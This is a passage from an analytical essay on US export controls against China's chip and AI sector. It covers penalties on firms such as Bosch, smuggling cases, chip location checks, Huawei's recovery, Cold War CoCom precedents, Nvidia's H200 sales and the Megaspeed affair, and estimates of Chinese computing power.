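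Bosch received an even smaller penalty. In June 2026 the German company agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of unlicensed sales to Huawei, as Morales (2026) reported in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*. If Bosch made a 20 percent profit on those sales (an assumed figure), it earned about $14 million, so the penalty would deter a similar firm only if it expected at least a 40 percent chance of paying it. Bosch's annual sales are around €90 billion, so the penalty could hardly have affected its results. Under a new Justice Department policy, Bosch also avoided prosecution because it cooperated, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The policy usefully gives companies a reason to report their own violations, but it also makes a fine large enough to alarm them less likely.

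Fines for export control violations are rising and pending legislation could raise them further, while the government has slowed its training and outreach for companies, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) explains that people who wilfully break the FDPR can go to prison for up to 20 years, but that the criminal fine of up to $1 million is small compared with the value of a large shipment. According to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led him to resign for 11 days. Fishman had named Huang as someone who would need to fear for his company's results, but he had in mind a financial penalty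 rather than political pressure from Congress.

### Smuggling and the location of chips

Prosecutors have also brought smuggling cases. In March 2026 they charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. In October they arrested the owner of a small Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers with restricted chips, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). If the charges are true, investigators can find large schemes, but a lot of equipment had already got past the controls.

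The kind of threat Fishman describes is less effective against smugglers than against banks. A trader who sets up a company to resell servers has no large legitimate business to lose and can dissolve the company when investigators come close. American officials told researchers that a shell company can take only days to create, while uncovering what it does may take years.

Banks also see every payment that passes through them, whereas a chipmaker may lose sight of its product after the first sale. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would address this by requiring a way to check where exported AI chips are. One method is to have a server at a known location send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds,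 it must be within 1,500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. (The example is an illustration and isn't in the bill.)

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. If Foster's account is right, the company's reluctance was a bigger obstacle than the technology, as Fishman's argument would predict. Some of the bill's supporters also have commercial interests, including three companies that develop location technology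 and wrote to Congress in favour of it.

The bill may not require much. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets Commerce choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that such inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips in time for a visit. In mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill.

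Commerce has meanwhile given chip companies duties like those of banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether they have Chinese owners. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from the licence requirement. Banks had similar duties for years before the large fines made them take sanctions seriously, so the rule's effect will depend on whether Commerce punishes firms that investigate badly.

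### Huawei's recovery

ITIF argues that the campaign against Huawei backfired. It wants countries to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks and says China's subsidies gave the company an unfair advantage. But it judges export controls largely by their effect on American companies, and concludes that Washington should impose them only with allies.

Huawei's share of the world market for telecom equipment rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. After losing access to Google's version of Android, it built its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which runs on about a billion devices. Huawei says it had replaced more than 13,000 components by 2023. ITIF estimates that American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. Huawei had been spending about a third of its operating costs on American suppliers, and ITIF assumed that this share fell to 15 percent.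 It compared several scenarios for how fast Huawei would have grown and whether it would have dropped American suppliers anyway. The estimate gives an idea of what the policy cost, but it is weak evidence of whether the policy failed, because the policy was meant to stop those sales.

Other figures in the same report show severe damage to Huawei. Its share of the world's smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4 percent by December 2024. Its share of smartphone processors fell from 16 percent in 2020 to zero in 2022, then rose to 4 percent in early 2025. Its total revenue had not fully recovered either.

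Lind and Mastanduno (2025) note in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, that Huawei could build 5G base stations with older 28-nanometre chips instead of the 7-nanometre chips it had lost. Leading phones need the most advanced chips, so the FDPR hit Huawei's phones much harder than the network equipment that had originally worried Washington.

Huawei also had unusual advantages. It had been preparing since a 2012 congressional report called it a security risk, and its stock of raw materials grew by 86 percent in 2018 alone. It then had more than a year to buy more between its addition to the Entity List and the tightening of the FDPR. China's central and local governments have since provided about $30 billion for chip plants, and the state-owned China Mobile gave Huawei 60 percent of its contracts for 5G stations in 2021. By 2024 Huawei earned 71 percent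 of its revenue in China.

ITIF's claim that the controls made Huawei more innovative is less clearly supported. The company had more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020, and the growth slowed after the restrictions. Research took up a larger share of revenue partly because revenue had fallen. HarmonyOS is the best evidence for ITIF's view, but it grew out of work Huawei had begun years earlier.

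### The Cold War precedent

The United States had tried to hold back a rival's technology before. In 1949 it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, with most of its NATO allies, and Japan later joined. The group kept lists of technology that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. CoCom is in some ways a better comparison for chip controls than the Iran sanctions are, because it also aimed to limit a rival's capability for as long as the rivalry lasted. Lind and Mastanduno, who also reviewed Fishman's book, draw three pessimistic lessons from CoCom.

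They argue that export controls tend to grow. CoCom was supposed to cover military technology, but American officials kept finding civilian products with military uses, and in the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Sullivan promised a "small yard" of controlled technology with a "high fence" around it. A year after the October 2022 rules, Washington extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added controls on memory chips for AI systems and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reasons to object.

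CoCom's controls also leaked. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal Western technology. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it build quieter submarine propellers, and Toshiba agreed to the sale after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In Lind and Mastanduno's view, the Soviet Union was held back most by its planned economy, which could not make good use of what it stole. Installing new technology could make factory managers miss their quotas. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

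This is a strong argument against expecting controls to keep China behind permanently, but weaker evidence that they achieve nothing. The article cites a leading historian of the subject who thought CoCom "probably" did delay Soviet military development. A delay of a few years might matter far more for AI, which is changing so fast, than it did for submarine propellers.

The third lesson is that allies may refuse to cooperate. In the early 1980s, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its sanctions to them. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. CoCom members did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Soviet bloc, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands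 had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose a new CoCom, which would force allies to choose sides openly, and would prefer a short list of controls that allies can accept.

Foreign companies can also respond to the FDPR by removing American technology from their products, much as central banks can move their reserves out of dollars. Foreign companies did this after Washington tightened its controls on satellites, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Advanced chipmaking tools are much harder to replace, but the Commerce Department has given their buyers a reason to try. Under a December 2024 rule, a single American chip in the plant that made a tool can bring the tool under US control.

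## How China responded and what became of the limits on its AI compute

Fishman ends *Chokepoints* by arguing that countries can have only two of three things at once: economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition. He calls this the geoeconomic impossible trinity. Economic security here means not having to fear that a foreign government will cut off something the country needs.

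In his January 2026 interview with the Brussels Economic Security Review, Fishman explained the idea with three periods. During the Cold War, the West and the Soviet Union were rivals but traded little, so both felt economically secure. In the 1990s the rivalry faded. Western companies relied on Chinese parts and Europe bought Russian gas, because nobody saw why a friendly government would withhold them. Over the past 10 to 15 years the rivalry has returned while the trade has continued, and governments no longer feel secure. Fishman doubts that they can tolerate this insecurity for long. He thinks they are more likely to give up trade than rivalry, so he predicts that countries will depend on each other substantially less within ten years.

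The trinity is a rule of thumb, because all three parts are matters of degree. Trade between the United States and China could fall by half without making Americans any safer, if the remaining half included rare earths. The prediction also covers two very different futures. The United States could trade more with its allies and less with China and Russia, or every country could try to make everything itself. Fishman said Trump was moving toward the second, and fears it could make wars of conquest more likely, since a country that can't count on buying resources has more reason to seize them.

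### Tariffs against rare earths

In April 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country, and the rate on Chinese goods soon passed 100 percent. China retaliated with its own tariffs and began requiring licences to export rare earths. Fishman recounts in *Foreign Affairs* that within weeks Ford temporarily closed a factory that makes its Explorer because it had run short of magnets, and Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. The Trump administration agreed to scale back the tariffs, and China suspended the restrictions.

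The same thing happened again a few months later, when the Commerce Department tightened its export controls and China announced a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths. The plan resembled the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) because it covered foreign-made goods that contained Chinese inputs. Washington withdrew its new rule under a truce that autumn and also began to ease its restrictions on Nvidia's chips.

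The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China had "escalation dominance", meaning it could answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one. He concluded that Washington should avoid a confrontation until it depended less on Chinese goods. Fishman thinks this underestimates the United States. In 2018, American export controls brought the Chinese telecom company ZTE close to collapse within weeks, and it survived only because Xi Jinping personally asked Trump for a reprieve. In Fishman's view, the United States still has such weapons but is unwilling to bear the economic pain of using them.

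The events of 2025 fit Posen's argument better in the short run. ZTE is a weak precedent because, as Fishman told the Brussels Economic Security Review, China had been preparing for economic warfare since Trump's first term.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump allowed sales of the H200 to "approved customers", with a 25 percent cut for the government, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Trump had declined to approve the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for China.

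A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 capped exports of H200s and similar chips to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips.

Far fewer arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was restricting the trade more than the United States was. Beijing issued import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay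 outside the Chinese mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says most were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

Analysts have offered two explanations for why China turned away AI chips despite being short of them. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that China had refused the H20 to bargain for something better. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, thinks Beijing wants to preserve demand for its own chip industry. China kept refusing most deliveries after Washington offered the much better H200, which favours Feldgoise's explanation, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

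Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, announced the decision on 17 November.

### The Nvidia controversy

Huang had resigned over his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies. Its Nvidia chips are in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American export controls had allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not buy, but investigators suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of the chips on to China, which would be illegal. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

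The affair divided Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

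Separately, three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The claims about Megaspeed also come mostly from unnamed officials. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), nobody had announced charges by 1 December, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

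In mid-November the US government moved to close the rental route with the Commerce rule on customer checks and licences. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips, and companies whose pending sales need a new licence have 90 days to get one. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although Commerce issued it. In 2019 the Treasury had resisted a tougher China policy, which Commerce carried out.

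Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. A year of licensed sales to China at the third quarter's pace would have brought in less than $10 billion. Not all of the revenue at risk comes from Chinese users, but the comparison suggests that the long argument over H200 licences concerned the smaller part of China's access to American chips.

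Trump and Xi were conspicuously friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule. China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month, and the two governments had until 10 January to extend their trade truce (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

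In January Fishman expected Washington to stay relaxed about chip sales unless Trump and Xi had a serious falling-out. The restrictions tightened because of a scandal in the United States, even though the two leaders had not fallen out.

### How much computing power is at stake

A country's annual output of AI computing power is roughly the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. In December 2025 McGuire used this method in *China's AI Chip Deficit* to estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those figures assume that Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025 and keeps expanding fast. In his middle scenario, Huawei produces less than 3 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2027.

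Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can't get the machines it needs to move beyond 7-nanometre chips, a generation Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. According to Huawei's published plans, its new chips for 2026 will have less processing power than its existing Ascend 910C.

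Memory is another limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make enough processors for up to 1.5 million AI chips in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 of them, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory that Washington had restricted in December 2024.

These are forecasts from late 2025 and could be well off. They depend on company plans, and even estimates of Huawei's output that year ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of the chips Huawei sold as its own may have come from Taiwan. That would make China's own production weaker than Huawei's sales suggest.

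The table below compares Huawei's expected output in 2026 with the H200s that China could have bought, with both measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a similar chip to the H200 but with slower memory. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. For simplicity, the table counts every Huawei chip as 0.6 of an H100 and every H200 as one H100.

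| Chips for China in 2026 | Number | Performance per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, in McGuire's middle scenario | 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 600,000 |
| H200s, if sales had reached the American cap | 890,000 | 1 | 890,000 |
| H200s sold in the third quarter, assuming $30,000 each | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |

American chip sales at the cap would have given China about one and a half times the computing power of Huawei's whole output for the year. The third-quarter sales added about 13 percent. The table leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and smuggled and rented chips. Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia alone were worth five times that quarter's licensed sales.

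### Why the gap between models proves little

The best Chinese AI models are some months behind the best American ones. Neither the existence of this gap nor its small size proves whether the controls work.

Chinese companies developed their models partly with chips that the controls barred them from buying. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who specialises in export controls, said the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. A small gap between American and Chinese models could therefore mean that computing power matters less than Washington thinks, or that Chinese companies got plenty of it anyway. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. A trailing company can also catch up cheaply by copying published methods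 or training on a stronger model's answers.

The quality of a country's best model is also a poor guide to how widely the country can use it. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has a twentieth of the other's computing power. The country with less computing power can answer only about a twentieth as many requests and will have fewer chips left over for research. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. DeepSeek's statements are better evidence that the controls have some effect than any comparison of test scores.

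### Should the United States sell or withhold chips?

McGuire wants the controls to stay tight. He argues that computing power is the one clear American advantage, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. He calculated that if Nvidia had sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would have acquired more computing power that year than it could make for itself until at least 2028. He also called the January rule strategically incoherent and unenforceable.

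Fishman makes a strong case that China can't yet replace Nvidia. He also treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls are working, but it shows only that they have restricted what China can make. Their effect on the computing power available to Chinese companies depends on smuggling and on rented chips, which Washington began to restrict only in November 2026.

In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. McGuire's figures don't contradict this, because they run only to 2027 and Wessner is concerned with what happens after the delay.

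Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) takes the opposite view from McGuire, arguing that depriving China of American chips pushes it to develop its own and that American companies should be able to sell there. But in 2026 Washington allowed sales and Beijing still held its companies back from buying, which counts against this argument. James thinks the approval came too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. If James is right, Brookings may have been correct about what the bans would do, but lifting them no longer solves the problem.

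Part of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. Fishman gives the example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If Washington wants to deter an invasion by threatening to cut off chips, he argues, it should first make China more dependent on American technology and hold the cutoff in reserve. If it wants to weaken China so that an invasion is less likely to succeed, it should cut off the chips now. Lutnick wanted to get China "addicted" to American chips, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter restrictions. The H200 policy served neither aim well, because China bought too few chips to become dependent on them and the approvals still eased some of the pressure that tighter controls would have maintained.

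### When each side's precautions threaten the other

In October 2026, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Tan raised the more basic objection that each state's search for chokepoints makes all states less secure. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which a state arms itself for protection, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

Their main example is the MATCH Act, a bill aimed at the older chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML still sells to China. It would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Its supporters think it would close a gap in the controls. But it would also give China even more reason to build its own machines and keep its rare-earth restrictions ready. The Dutch, who agreed to earlier limits only under pressure, would have more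 reason to worry about their dependence on the United States.

Some evidence of such a cycle already exists. Fishman said in Goldman Sachs' *Global Institute Dialogues* that China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on its chip industry in response to American controls, and that the US government has bought a large stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials in response to Chinese controls. European governments are paying for alternatives to American cloud services, although the US has not yet used those services as a weapon against them.

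The argument is weaker as a guide to what Washington should do about AI chips. A security dilemma is easiest to escape when both sides mainly want to be safe, because each can then reassure the other. American officials have said they want to stay as far ahead of China as possible, and no reassurance from Beijing would satisfy that aim. The 2025 truce also shows that being able to hurt each other can make both governments more cautious, at least for a time.

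Fishman agrees with much of the diagnosis but wants to keep the economic weapons. His 2026 essay asks Congress to require its approval for sanctions on more sectors and to restrict the president's power to sanction treaty allies. He wants the United States to coordinate with allies on both sanctions and supplies. He praises a proposal for the United States, the EU, Japan and others to set minimum prices for critical minerals and jointly finance mines and refineries. These need to be large enough to break China's near-monopoly and able to expand quickly in a crisis, but they don't need to replace Chinese production.

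Fishman also told the Brussels Economic Security Review that restricting China is not enough in a technology race. He said the United States also has to invest at home, and that China has more practice with industrial policy. Wessner agrees. But Fishman warns that allies who each try to become self-sufficient can make one another poorer. He cites research by economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, who found that when a country leaves a shared market, the market becomes less valuable to the rest, which encourages them to leave too.

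Congress has so far been more interested in stopping the president from relaxing controls than from imposing sanctions. Besides the bill on allied exports, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.
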